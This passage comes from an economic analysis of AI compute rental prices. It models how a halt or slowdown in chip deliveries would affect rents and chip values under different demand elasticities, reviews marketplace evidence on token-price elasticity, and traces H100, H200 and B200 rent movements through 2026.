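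Flat deliveries have a much smaller effect, partly because they don't fall short of the plan until year 3. If deliveries stayed at 50 a year from year 2, the rents at elasticity 1 would be $3, $4 and $6.

Elasticity matters even more than the type of stall. The halt raises a chip's value by 44 per cent at an elasticity of 2, but by more than 550 per cent at 0.5. Only a few estimates of the real elasticity exist, and they disagree.

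### What changes if the assumptions change

The next table starts from the halt at elasticity 1, where the chip's value rises by 124 per cent. Each row changes one assumption.

| Assumption in the scenario | Alternative | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is certain of the halt | Buyers see an even chance of it | Value rises to only $105,800 |
| No chips wear out | A tenth fail each year | Later rents rise to $6.67 and $14.81 |
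| Every chip is always busy | Chips are 80% busy in year 1 and can become fully busy | Later rents fall to $4.80 and $9.60 |
| No other supply appears | Another source adds 50 chips in year 3 | Year 3 rent falls to $8 |
| Elasticity stays at 1 | It rises to 2 in year 3 as customers find ways to save | Year 3 rent falls to $6 |
| Planned rent stays at $3 | Extra supply was due to cut it to $2 and then $1 | Planned value is $45,000, so the rise is 225% |
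| No running costs | Running a chip costs $0.32 an hour | Both values fall by $7,000, so the rise is 139% |
| A chip is worthless after three years | It earns $3 an hour in year 4 with or without the halt | Both values rise by about $18,000, so the rise is 97% |
| Investors discount at 10% | They discount at 20% | Both values fall, and the rise is 115% |

If a tenth of the chips wear out and fail each year, the rent on the rest rises. At an elasticity of 1, the higher rent exactly makes up for the failures, so the expected income from a chip bought in year 1 doesn't change.

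The scenario also assumes that software stays the same. If better software doubled each chip's output, a chip-hour would produce twice as many tokens, but the extra supply would lower the price of each token. If the elasticity of demand is 1, these effects cancel out and the rent doesn't change. At an elasticity of 2 the rent would rise by 41 per cent, and at 0.5 it would halve. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, found that growing demand for chips had more than offset the price falls from greater efficiency. That doesn't show that elasticity is above 1, because better models also brought in new customers. Similarly, according to Fortune, the research firm Gartner has warned that even a 90 per cent fall in the cost of running models wouldn't make AI cheaper for businesses, partly because agents use far more tokens per task.

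A higher price should eventually bring in more supply, but probably not within three years. In an August 2026 interview, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objected to Dylan Patel (no relation), the founder of SemiAnalysis, that high prices should draw in new supply. He estimated that about $6 billion of investment in chip factories would be enough to produce a gigawatt of chips every year, a small sum compared with the revenue those chips could earn. Dylan Patel replied that demand takes a long time to reach the far end of the supply chain. Carl Zeiss, which makes the mirrors for ASML's machines, had only recently accepted that it needed to make enough for 100 machines a year by the end of the decade.

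Finally, the scenario assumes that every chip earns the current rent. But an owner who has already rented a chip out for three years at $3 gains nothing from the halt. The customer gains about $81,000 per chip instead, because it pays $3 for something that will soon cost $6 and then $12.

### How much could the highest bidders pay?

A rent of $12 an hour would be four times the planned rate, but the leading labs might be able to pay it. Dylan Patel said that compute usually cost $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, while Anthropic's revenue had reached as much as $50 million. For Anthropic and OpenAI to secure about 70 per cent of the world's compute in 2028, he expected that they would have to pay between $25 million and $50 million. If these are yearly figures and a megawatt supports 480 GPUs, they convert as follows:

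| Per megawatt, per year | Per GPU-hour |
|---|---|
| $10 million | $2.40 |
| $15 million | $3.60 |
| $25 million | $5.90 |
| $50 million | $11.90 |

Rent of $50 million per megawatt would have taken all the revenue Anthropic earned from a megawatt in mid-2026. Anthropic would have to earn more from each chip to afford much of its compute at that price. The scenario's price of $48 would require about $200 million in revenue per megawatt, so an elasticity of 0.5 probably couldn't hold at such high rents.

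Dwarkesh Patel argues in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* that if an H100 could do the work of a human software engineer, it should rent for more than $250,000 a year at current pay. That is about $28.50 an hour, or 15 times the spot price when he wrote.

But a chip's market rent depends on the least valuable job that chips are still used for. Ten million extra software engineers would take on less valuable work than the first thousand. Dwarkesh Patel answers that skilled immigration doesn't generally reduce wages in the long run, because new workers also create new work. He accepts that this might not hold for such a large and sudden increase. Dylan Patel expects the cost of a software engineer to fall if AI adds a million of them.

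Dwarkesh Patel also admits that predictions of lasting scarcity have a poor record. The biologist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that a group of commodities would become more expensive between 1980 and 1990. He lost because producers and users found ways to get by with less. Patel thinks compute is different because its supply responds more slowly than that of metals and it has fewer substitutes. His argument is good for the next few years but weaker over a decade.

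He argues that growth in compute will slow even without an earthquake or a blockade. He attributes the yearly tripling of labs' compute to the combined effect of better chips (1.4 times), new factories (1.2 times) and the diversion of wafers from other products to AI (1.8 times). Eventually there will be no more wafers to divert, and growth would then fall to about 1.7 times a year. If demand at current prices kept tripling, rents would rise by about 80 per cent a year at an elasticity of 1, or 34 per cent at 2. Anyone who follows the chip industry can see this limit coming, so prices in long contracts may already include some of the increase.

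Expensive compute would also favour the best models. Suppose two labs each need an hour on a chip to do the same job, and the lab with the better model charges $3 on top of the chip's cost while the other charges $1. When the chip costs $2 an hour, the better model is 67 per cent more expensive. When the chip costs $12, it is 15 per cent more expensive. Economists call this the Alchian–Allen effect. It would help the strongest labs keep their customers as chip rents rose, and outbid other labs for chips.

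### How news of a later cut reaches today's rent

When oil traders expect a shortage next year, they can buy oil now and store it, which raises today's price. They can't do this with compute because it can't be stored. *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本* (杨), a Chinese report on plans for compute futures, cites research showing that this breaks the usual link between current and future commodity prices. In the scenario, the rent in year 1 is $3 in every row. It changes only if people respond to news of the supply cut by changing how they use or rent chips now.

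#### Longer contracts

The prices of long contracts rise first. In the halt scenario with an elasticity of 1, a one-year contract should still cost $3 an hour and a two-year contract about $4.43. A three-year contract should cost $6.72, so a customer who signs one would pay more than double the current rent from the first day.

The same arithmetic works in reverse, so contract prices show what the market expects. If a one-year contract costs $3 an hour and a two-year contract costs $4.43 an hour, that implies a price of $6 an hour for the second year. A list of such prices for different dates is called a forward curve, and the data company Silicon Data publishes one covering up to 36 months ahead. SiliconANGLE reported that in April 2026 the curve showed some businesses paying more than the current rate to secure future chips.

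However, a rising curve may mean that the market expects short supply, growing demand, or both, as a post on the CFA UK community site explains. A falling curve may mean that new chips are coming or that demand is weakening. To tell whether a stall is the cause, an observer would need to check whether the curve moved on the day of news about chip supply.

An active futures market would make such movements easier to see. CME Group, which runs the largest American futures exchanges, planned to list contracts on the rental prices of Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips on 5 October 2026. According to *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* (Dina, 2026), the contracts would give compute its first public reference price. But Campbell reported in September, in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*, that CME wouldn't have regulatory approval in time.

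Futures on the chips themselves would be harder to design. *AI Token Futures Market* points out that Nvidia releases a new generation every 18 to 24 months, so a chip for delivery in a year might be out of date when it arrived. A halt would remove that problem, but Nvidia would still strongly influence the price.

In early 2026 customers were already making longer commitments. SemiAnalysis found that they had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September, and that some had renewed H100 contracts for four years. Smaller AI companies were signing for more than four years and paying over 20 per cent in advance, which had been unusual. Customers that sign early can gain a lasting advantage over rivals. Rosa Del Mar's *Compute Procurement Contracts And Pricing* (2026), a summary of an earlier interview with Dylan Patel, notes that labs without long contracts may have to outbid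 other customers as short ones expire.

#### Hoarding

A long contract doesn't reduce the supply of compute if the customer uses the chips. But today's rent rises if customers take chips before they have work for them. If customers left 10 of the 100 chips idle in year 1, the other 90 would rent for $3.33 an hour at an elasticity of 1, or $3.70 at 0.5.

Paying for idle chips makes sense only if a customer doubts it can find others later. That doubt is reasonable when providers keep their posted prices fixed and sell out. SemiAnalysis reported that customers with on-demand chips were refusing to give them up, even after prices rose. It had also heard of customers subletting part of their capacity, which keeps the chips in use and limits how much hoarding raises rental prices.

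Storing new chips in a warehouse makes sense only for an owner with nowhere to run them. An owner with a powered building can rent a chip out while its price rises, and so earn both the rent and the gain in value.

Hoarding the equipment and materials that limit production is more profitable. Dylan Patel described people buying gas turbines to resell to data centres, and joked that anyone who could get an ASML machine for $400 million should hold it and later sell it for over $1 billion. Some buyers reserve materials instead. In mid-2026, after Chinese export licensing delayed supplies of indium phosphide, which is used in optical parts, Lumentum put down about $87 million to reserve supply from the manufacturer AXT through 2031, according to Asia Times.

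#### Earlier training

Labs can't store computing time, but they can use it now to produce things they will need later, such as trained models. If they expect compute rents to rise, they may train earlier, which would raise this year's rents and lower next year's.

In the halt at elasticity 1, suppose labs move enough work from year 2 to year 1 to use 20 chips at the old rent. The rent in year 1 rises from $3 to $3.60, and the rent in year 2 falls from $6 to $5.40. If they move enough work to use 50 chips, the rent is $4.50 in both years. Labs can't move all their work forward, because some of it, such as answering users' questions, can't be done until users ask.

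Better software gives labs a reason to wait. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, so a run that needs 300 chips today would need only 100 in a year. Waiting would cut the cost of the run by 67 per cent if the rent stayed the same, and by 33 per cent if it doubled. The later run would cost more only if the rent more than tripled.

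Labs often train now rather than wait, because a better model starts earning money sooner. A halt would therefore bring forward some runs that labs had narrowly decided to postpone, but it wouldn't make every lab rush to train.

#### Older chips

Owners would also keep old chips longer, which lowers today's rent. If they had planned to replace 5 chips in year 1 and instead keep them running alongside the 100, the rent falls to $2.86 at elasticity 1. This requires enough space and power for all 105. If the old chips were occupying space meant for new ones, keeping them would only prevent the total from shrinking.

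An old chip that stays in use may not be available to everyone. SemiAnalysis found that large labs were renewing their contracts for H100s and H200s, so these chips never returned to the market for shorter rentals. A small customer looking for a one-year contract could face a shortage even if owners had not retired any chips.

#### Buying because prices are rising

Expectations can also push prices too high. SemiAnalysis describes a cycle in which neoclouds see rents rising and rush to buy hardware before it gets more expensive, which makes it scarcer. Investors who expect the halt might then pay $146,300 for a chip. If the planned chips arrived after all, each one they bought would be worth only $65,400, less than half what they paid.

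### Why compute might become cheaper instead

A supply cut could also reduce demand for compute today. Much of that demand comes from research, which is worthwhile only if a lab can later use the results on many chips. Gwern argues similarly in *Slowing Moore's Law* that research into better chips would be useless if all the factories had been destroyed.

With the planned chip supply, a discovery that made chips 5 per cent more productive in years 2 and 3 would add as much output as 10 extra chips in year 2 and 20 in year 3. In the halt, it would add only as much as 5 extra chips in each year, but each would earn a higher rent.

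| Elasticity | Value of the discovery as planned | Value in the halt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $788,000 | $449,000 | −43% |
| 1 | $788,000 | $788,000 | None |
| 0.5 | $788,000 | $2,628,000 | +233% |

These figures leave out interest. In them, a halt makes this kind of research less valuable only if elasticity is above 1. If it is below 1, compute becomes so expensive that saving some of it is worth more than before, even though there are fewer chips to improve.

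The value of other research depends on how many chips there will be, whatever they cost. Small experiments to prepare for a training run on 300 chips lose most of their value if the world will never have more than 100. A halt would therefore shift research from preparing for very large runs to making existing chips more productive. If research had been using 40 of the 100 chips and its total fell by a quarter, today's rent would drop to $2.85 with an elasticity of 2.

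It is unclear how much of today's demand is exposed to this effect. Dwarkesh Patel believes that labs have been moving towards serving users, which took about a quarter of OpenAI's spending on compute in 2024 and probably at least half by the time he wrote. According to 许's Chinese summary of the August interview, *SemiAnalysis创始人：到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, Dylan Patel instead expects labs to put most of their new compute into developing their next models, because they expect a higher return from that than from selling tokens. If he is right, demand for compute will depend more on what labs expect to happen later.

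Rules on AI could reduce demand too. Dylan Patel argued that when labs hold back their best models for safety reasons, they earn less per megawatt and can't bid as much for chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would reduce demand more directly, by banning large training runs.

A financial slump could have a larger effect. 许 reports Dylan Patel's forecast that AI investment will total about $11 trillion between 2024 and 2029, of which more than $5 trillion would have to be borrowed. If a halt in chip supply convinced investors that AI companies would grow more slowly, labs might lose the money they use to rent chips for training. Lenders would probably also charge higher interest. In the user-cost example with g at 0, raising r from 10 to 15 per cent cuts the purchase price from $78,750 to $63,000.

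The size of the stall determines how easily a slump could outweigh it. In year 3 of the scenario, customers would have wanted 400 chips at $3. The rent stays above $3 unless demand falls short of that by more than:

- 75 per cent in a halt, which leaves 100 chips;
- 25 per cent with flat deliveries, which leave 300;
- 12.5 per cent if deliveries grow by half, which leaves 350.

These limits don't depend on elasticity. A slump could easily cancel the effect of slower growth, but only an extraordinarily severe one could offset two years without new chips.

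Today's rent is much easier to push down, because the number of chips hasn't changed yet. Suppose 100 chips would otherwise be available for 100 chips' worth of work, but labs bring forward enough training to use 10 more, customers leave 5 idle, and owners keep 3 old ones they had planned to retire. There are then 98 chips for 110 chips' worth of work. Today's rent rises only if cancelled research and lost funding remove less than 12 chips' worth.

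The rent and the purchase price can therefore move in opposite directions. If deliveries halt and a slump leaves demand 20 per cent below plan in all three years, the rents at elasticity 1 are $2.40, $4.80 and $9.60. Today's rent is 20 per cent lower than planned, but a chip is worth $117,000, which is 79 per cent more than planned. If deliveries stay flat in the same slump, the rents are $2.40, $2.40 and $3.20, and a chip is worth 12 per cent less than planned.

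A calculator for a Stanford course sets the growth of compute supply equal to that of the slowest-growing input among chips, memory, energy and networking, and predicts higher prices whenever demand grows faster. This works reasonably well for next year's rental prices if the demand forecast already allows for a slump. But because the calculator compares growth in supply and demand over the same period, it can't explain why a three-year contract might become more expensive today while chips rented by the hour become cheaper.

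## How much would buyers cut back if compute became dearer?

If chip rents doubled, customers would probably cut their use of AI by about a third or less in the first few months. This estimate is rough because most of the evidence comes from sales of tokens rather than rentals of chips, and demand for the two responds differently to price.

### Evidence from a token marketplace

OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers buy tokens from hundreds of AI models. Its prices and sales are public, and developers can switch models by changing one name in their code.

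Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, compared companies that host the same open model, which anyone can download and run. A host that charged 10 per cent more sold about 11 per cent fewer tokens, an elasticity of 1.1. But customers who leave an expensive host can buy the same model from another, and OpenRouter's software sends some requests to cheaper hosts. If every host raised its price, customers would have fewer alternatives. Demirer and colleagues therefore expect a much smaller elasticity for the whole market, at least in the short run.

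Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, compared 261 versions of AI models, allowing for differences in ability and speed. A version that cost 10 per cent more had a share of tokens about 7 per cent smaller, an elasticity of about 0.7. The true response is larger if expensive models have advantages that benchmarks miss. Zhang and colleagues also tried to use DeepSeek's very cheap models of January 2025 as a natural experiment, but the same calculation gave similar results for other eight-week periods, so it wasn't measuring the effect of DeepSeek's prices. Labs' profit margins imply a higher elasticity, of about 1.4 to 1.9. A seller facing an elasticity below 1 could earn more by raising its price, so the lower estimate makes sense only if labs are giving up profit to grow.

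A sale in mid-2026 gives another estimate. OpenAI cut the list price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 per cent and GPT-5.6 Terra by 20 per cent, and OpenRouter customers paid half the new list price until 14 August. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily use of Luna rose 13.8-fold at 90 per cent off, and use of Terra rose 5.6-fold at 60 per cent off. Those figures imply elasticities of 1.1 for Luna and 1.9 for Terra.

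However, both models were less than three weeks old when the sale began, so their use would probably have grown anyway. About three-quarters of the market share they gained came from other companies' models. When the sale ended, both prices doubled, but daily use over the next six days was 38 per cent higher than the average during the sale.

| Source | What it compares | Elasticity | Likely error for the whole market |
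|---|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | Hosts of the same open model | 1.1 | Too high |
| Zhang and colleagues | Different models, allowing for ability | 0.7 to about 2 | Could be either |
| OpenRouter | Two models before and during a sale | 1.1 and 1.9 | Too high |

*State of AI* (2026) reports a much lower figure, in which a 10 per cent lower price is associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use. This figure comes from a simple comparison of cheap and expensive models. Expensive models are often better, so the comparison is weak evidence of how use would change if a model's price changed.

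All these estimates describe developers who can switch easily. Large companies with negotiated contracts and people who use chatbots are mostly absent from OpenRouter, and they may respond more slowly. Even on OpenRouter, Zhang and colleagues estimate that only about 12 per cent of developers reconsider their choice of model in a given week. At that rate, it takes five or six weeks for half the response to a price change to occur.

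### From token prices to chip rents

Suppose a lab charges $4 per million tokens, of which $2 pays for chip rent and $2 covers everything else, including profit. If the rent doubles to $4 and the lab passes on the increase, the token price rises by half, to $6. If the price elasticity of demand for tokens is 1, customers buy a third fewer tokens, so the lab needs a third fewer chips. If the token price had doubled, customers would have bought half as many tokens as before.

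The last column below shows how much rents would have to rise to halve chip use, as they might in a severe shortage.

| Elasticity of demand for tokens | Fall in chip use if rent doubles | Rent needed to halve chip use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% | 7 times the old rent |
| 1 | 33% | 3 times |
| 2 | 56% | 1.8 times |

When rents double, a token elasticity of 1 therefore corresponds to a rent elasticity of only about 0.6, so rents would rise further than in the previous section's scenario at an elasticity of 1. The difference shrinks at very high rents, because rent then makes up most of the token price.

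It is unclear how much of the token price goes on compute. Figures from Sacra, a company-research firm, imply that Anthropic spent 48 per cent of its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026 and 58 per cent in the third, but this includes work other than serving customers. PitchBook (2026) estimated a gross margin of about 44 per cent for the second quarter, which would leave costs at 56 per cent. *AI Value Capture*, a SemiAnalysis report (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026), estimated that Anthropic's margin on serving models had risen above 70 per cent, which would leave costs below 30 per cent. At a token elasticity of 1, a doubled rent would cut use by 23 per cent if compute is 30 per cent of the token price, and by 37 per cent if it is 58 per cent.

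Labs may not pass on the increase dollar for dollar either. In the example, a lab that kept the same percentage margin would double its price to $8, and customers would cut back accordingly. A lab that kept its price at $4 would have nothing left after paying the rent, but its customers would have no reason to use less. Anthropic seems to have absorbed some of its higher costs in the third quarter. It blamed its lower margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term compute.

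### Replacing compute with researchers

Labs also use chips for research, which has no token price. If compute becomes more expensive, a lab could run fewer experiments and hire more researchers to design them carefully. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily labs can do this by measuring how compute per employee changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

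In their simpler model, the elasticity of substitution is 2.58, meaning that a 1 per cent rise in the cost of compute relative to wages reduces compute per researcher by about 2.6 per cent. Their other model assumes that research progress depends on how many experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its largest models, and these experiments become more expensive as models grow. In that model the elasticity is about zero, so researchers can barely replace compute.

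The difference is large enough to change what a lab would do. Suppose it divides a fixed budget equally between researchers and compute, and rents double:

| Elasticity of substitution | Compute used for research | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | Falls by 75% | Rise by 50% |
| 0 | Falls by 33% | Fall by 33% |

The data can't show which model is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every lab's research compute was always a third of its training compute, because they had a figure only for OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the findings inconclusive and suggests randomly assigning research teams different amounts of staff and compute. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff or twice the compute.

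### Which users would stop buying?

SemiAnalysis argued in April 2026 that customers would tolerate much higher prices, and called demand "relatively inelastic (for now)". It reasoned that if users gain five to ten times what they pay for AI tools, rents can rise a long way before demand falls. The firm is itself a heavy user. Nishball and colleagues report that its spending on Anthropic's models had reached a rate of $10.95 million a year, and that its total token bill was about 30 per cent of what it paid its employees.

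How much customers would cut back depends on how many jobs are only just worth their price, which an average gain doesn't show. Suppose customers use AI for 100 jobs that cost $1 each. Ten are worth $30 each, 30 are worth $5 each and 60 are worth $1.20 each. Together they are worth $522, more than five times their cost. Yet if the price rises to $1.50, the 60 jobs worth $1.20 are no longer worth doing.

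The result is similar if the elasticity is greater than 1 and the same at every price. Users' average benefit is then the price they pay multiplied by elasticity / (elasticity − 1). A benefit of five times the price implies an elasticity of 1.25, and ten times implies 1.11, so doubling the token price would cut use by 54 to 58 per cent. SemiAnalysis could therefore be right about the gains but wrong about how large a price rise customers would accept.

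The heaviest users may be the first to cut back. *Elastic Expectations* (Flight, 2026), a note from the trading firm Citadel Securities, uses spending data from more than 70,000 companies. Between October 2023 and July 2026, monthly AI spending per employee rose by $6,542 among the top 1 per cent of companies and by $9.63 at the median. A typical company might barely notice if a monthly bill of around $10 per employee doubled, but a heavy user would have good reason to look for uses it could drop, such as agents that repeat each other's work.

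Prices also vary widely by use. In late 2025, developers on OpenRouter paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search-engine optimisation and $0.17 for translation, according to Demirer and colleagues. Users who have already chosen the cheapest models have few ways to save except by using AI less.

### Substitutes, from the fastest to the slowest

Customers can switch to a smaller model within a day. Tunguz (2026), in *Racing to Sustain Jevons' Paradox*, calculated that two mid-priced models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, scored 96 per cent as high on an intelligence index as the most expensive models, at about 40 per cent of the cost. Smaller models need less computing per token, so switching frees chips for other users.

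Many customers have so far ignored such savings. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost almost 90 per cent less than closed models of similar measured intelligence, but accounted for only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025. Either the benchmarks don't measure something that customers value, or customers don't care much about price, in which case a moderate increase might not make them switch to cheaper models either.

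Customers can also save by using fewer tokens per task. OpenAI charged twice as much per token for GPT-5.5 as for GPT-5.4, but *GPT-5.5 Price Increase* (Summerville, 2026) found that costs for customers who switched rose by 49 to 92 per cent. One reason was that the new model gave shorter answers to long prompts.

Making serving more efficient takes weeks or months. Nishball and colleagues found that one B300 chip running a DeepSeek model could produce about 1,000 tokens a second without three software improvements and about 14,000 with them. The improvements are spreading the model across many chips, reading prompts separately from writing answers, and predicting several tokens at once. A lab that already uses all three can't make the same gain again.

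OpenAI attributed its July 2026 price cuts to more efficient serving. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company said it had used GPT-5.6 Sol to find calculations that its chips could do in advance, skip or run at the same time. If efficiency explained the whole 80 per cent cut for Luna, each chip could serve five times as many tokens as before. But Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that OpenAI was under pressure from cheaper Chinese models, so it may have accepted a smaller profit.

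Older chips can help if their owners keep them running, but they are poor substitutes for new ones when serving large models. Nishball and colleagues estimate that Nvidia's GB300 produces about 17 times as many tokens as an H100 and costs only about 70 per cent more to own and run, so an H100 costs about ten times as much per token. The H100 compares much better in training, where SemiAnalysis found that it could sometimes offer the best value. In a shortage, labs might therefore move training onto old chips and keep the new ones for users. Some business customers also have GPUs they barely use, with as little as 5 per cent of capacity in use according to an estimate cited by the consulting firm BCG.

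Better algorithms take the longest, but they can save the most. Zhang and colleagues found that the price of a given level of AI ability fell by 71 per cent a year between early 2024 and October 2026, so the same money bought nearly 3.5 times as much as it had a year earlier. If chips improved at their usual 30 per cent a year, the remaining 2.7-fold annual gain came from other causes, including better models, more efficient serving and perhaps lower profit margins.

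If chip deliveries stopped, the pace of software improvement would depend partly on whether researchers' work can substitute for compute. If Whitfill and Wu's second model is right, a chip shortage would also slow the research that labs need to get more from each chip.

### Do cheaper tokens increase the use of compute?

More efficient AI might increase total demand for chips, an effect known as the Jevons paradox. The economist William Stanley Jevons noticed in the 19th century that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. OpenAI expects its price cuts to have a similar effect, and its *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* suggests that cheaper models could make it economical to analyse documents and classify customers' messages on a large scale.

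The usual condition for the paradox is an elasticity above 1, but the threshold may be much higher for chips. In the earlier example, doubling the number of tokens per chip cuts the rent per million tokens from $2 to $1, and the token price from $4 to $3. The lab would need more chips only if customers used more than twice as many tokens. Because the token price falls by only 25 per cent, that would require a token elasticity above 2.4, which is higher than any of the marketplace estimates.

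Use has grown far more over longer periods. According to Zhang and colleagues, the number of tokens bought by OpenRouter's customers rose from 12 billion a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion a week in October 2026. If falling prices for a given level of ability had caused all of that growth, the elasticity would be about 2.9. The true figure must be lower, because models also gained new abilities and OpenRouter attracted customers who had previously bought tokens elsewhere.

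Flight reports tentative evidence of the paradox in mid-2026. Token prices had fallen 40 per cent since the end of June, while AI spending per employee rose in July by 9 per cent at the median company and 49 per cent among the top 1 per cent. Chip rents had also recovered from their June low. Taken at face value, the spending figures imply elasticities of 1.2 and 1.8 respectively. But companies were already increasing their use of AI, and the price index also falls when customers move to cheaper models. One month of data isn't enough to separate these effects from a response to lower prices.

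### Limits instead of higher prices

Labs often respond to a shortage by restricting use, so their list prices understate how scarce compute is. Zhang and colleagues found that the list price of a closed model changed in fewer than 5 per cent of months. BCG reports that labs handled surges in demand with usage limits, queues and slower service while subscription fees stayed the same.

These restrictions can raise the real price a lot. Suppose a subscriber pays $100 a month and uses the full allowance of 50 million tokens, which works out to $2 per million. If the lab halves the allowance, the subscriber still pays $100 a month, but the price rises to $4 per million.

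Labs have several reasons to prefer usage limits to higher prices. A customer who leaves over a price rise may not come back when the shortage ends, and a lab with long rental contracts may still be paying the old rent for most of its chips. Limits also let a lab restrict the heaviest users of a flat-rate subscription without charging everyone more. But a limit can stop a valuable job while someone else's trivial one goes ahead, which is less likely with a higher price.

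In spring 2026 the compute shortage led some companies to change how they charged. Anthropic began moving business customers to a fee of $20 per user plus a charge for each token, and BCG reports that Anthropic linked the change to the shortage. OpenAI started charging by the token for its coding tool, Codex, and GitHub tightened the limits on its own coding tool. According to Nishball and colleagues, Anthropic also restricted its coding tool, Claude Code, to subscriptions costing at least $100 a month and blocked some outside software from using its subscriptions.

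Labs also dropped or restricted products. *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI* (Tunguz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report in which OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company was giving up some projects because it lacked compute. Anthropic limited its newest model to about 40 organisations, though partly for security reasons. CoreWeave raised its prices by 20 per cent and increased its minimum contract from one year to three. A customer that needed chips for only a year would have had to commit to spending 3.6 times as much as before.

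## What did compute prices do in 2026, as chips ran short and then eased?

In 2025 most people who followed the rental market expected older AI chips to lose their value quickly. They thought rents for the H100 and H200 would fall as Nvidia's new Blackwell chips arrived, which could do the same work much more cheaply. SemiAnalysis recalls that financial analysts criticised cloud companies for spreading the cost of their chips over six years. In theCUBE's 2026 interview *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*, Li, who runs the compute price data company Silicon Data, remembered people asking why anyone needed a price index if compute would only get cheaper.

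A one-year H100 contract typically cost $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023 and $1.45 to $1.95 in October 2025, according to the price history published with SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The midpoint fell from $3.05 to $1.70, or about 21 per cent a year. At that rate, the price would have been about $1.54 in March 2026. The actual price was $2.35, more than 50 per cent higher.

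For an owner, the error in the chip's value was bigger than the error in its starting rent. Suppose an investor in October 2025 expected an H100 to earn $1.70 an hour in its first year, 21 per cent less in each of the next two, and nothing after that. At 10 per cent interest and with no running costs, that investor would have valued the chip at about $30,200. An investor who expected $2.35 an hour for all three years would have valued it at $51,200, or 69 per cent more. The higher starting rent alone raises the value by 38 per cent, and keeping that rent flat raises the result by a further 22 per cent.

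### The shortage

Demand for H100s was already holding up in late 2025, which SemiAnalysis attributes to the spread of open models. In early 2026, AI agents and image and video generators added much more demand. Server prices also jumped in January because of memory costs, and some operators put off installing new chips.

| H100 rent per hour | One-year contract, typical range | Midpoint | On demand | SemiAnalysis composite index |
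|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $1.70 | $2.20–3.00 | $2.84 |
| December 2025 | $1.45–2.00 | $1.73 | $2.20–3.00 | $2.81 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $1.78 | $2.20–3.00 | $2.82 |
| February 2026 | $1.80–2.35 | $2.08 | Sold out | $2.83 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.35 | Sold out | $2.80 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | $2.40 | Sold out | No figure |

When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or H200s in March, half the providers it asked had none left.

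Expectations about rents made the shortage worse by changing how chip owners behaved. Before late 2025, neoclouds had spare chips and hurried to rent them out before the next generation pushed rents down. By March 2026 they could choose among customers and take their time. A hypothetical owner who signs a one-year contract today at $2 an hour takes in $17,520 per chip over the next 12 months. Leaving the chip idle for a month before signing brings in $18,469 over the same period if the rate rises to $2.30, but only $14,454 if it falls to $1.80. So an owner who expects rents to rise quickly can profit by holding chips back, which raises today's rent too.

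Rental prices for newer chips rose faster than the H100's. Ornn, another price-data company, publishes an index based on completed rental deals. Tunguz reports that the index price for the B200 rose from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 in late April. The B200's premium over the H200 grew from $0.28 to $1.80 over the same period, which implies that the H200 rose from $2.03 to $3.15. Tunguz points out that every major model release since September 2025 came just before or during a jump in B200 rents. This is weak evidence that the releases caused the jumps, because labs released models so often that almost any jump would have been close to a release.

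On those figures, the H200's rent rose by about 55 per cent in a few weeks. The midpoint for a one-year H100 contract rose only about 2 per cent, from $2.35 in March to $2.40 in April. The comparison is rough because Ornn's H200 figures are for spot rental. The gap is still surprisingly large, since the H200 is essentially an H100 with 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. One plausible reason is that large models and long agent tasks need a lot of memory, so customers who couldn't get Blackwell chips rented H200s instead.

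Token prices fell while chip rents rose, as Phillips (2026) reported in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*. From late August to late November, B200 rents rose 48 per cent and Anthropic's token prices fell 49 per cent, according to *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, a newsletter by Michael Parekh (2026). For rent to stay the same share of the token price, each chip would have had to produce 2.9 times as many tokens by late November. Some of that increase probably came from better software. Anthropic may also have accepted lower margins, and customers may have moved to its cheaper models.

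### Why price indices disagree

The H100 shortage did not show up in SemiAnalysis's composite H100 index, which barely moved between October 2025 and March 2026. Over the same period, SemiAnalysis's price for a one-year H100 contract rose 38 per cent.

The composite mixes prices from hyperscalers, neoclouds and online marketplaces with a survey of contract prices, and it gives hyperscalers more weight than the others. SemiAnalysis prefers sources whose prices tend to move to fixed list prices. Still, an on-demand provider that sells out at $2.80 may keep quoting that price even though nobody can rent a chip for it. The one-year figure comes from asking more than 100 buyers and sellers what contracts cost, so it reflects a shortage much sooner. It is less precise, though, with a typical range of $2.00 to $2.70 in March.

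Indices from different companies can be even further apart. The composite price of a B200 was $3.68 in April, while Ornn's index reached $4.95 late that month, about a third more. Rents were rising so fast that a difference of a few weeks could explain part of the gap. Li said in her interview that on-demand rents at neoclouds had risen 15 to 20 per cent since January for the A100, H100 and B200. Ornn's B200 index more than doubled between early March and late April.

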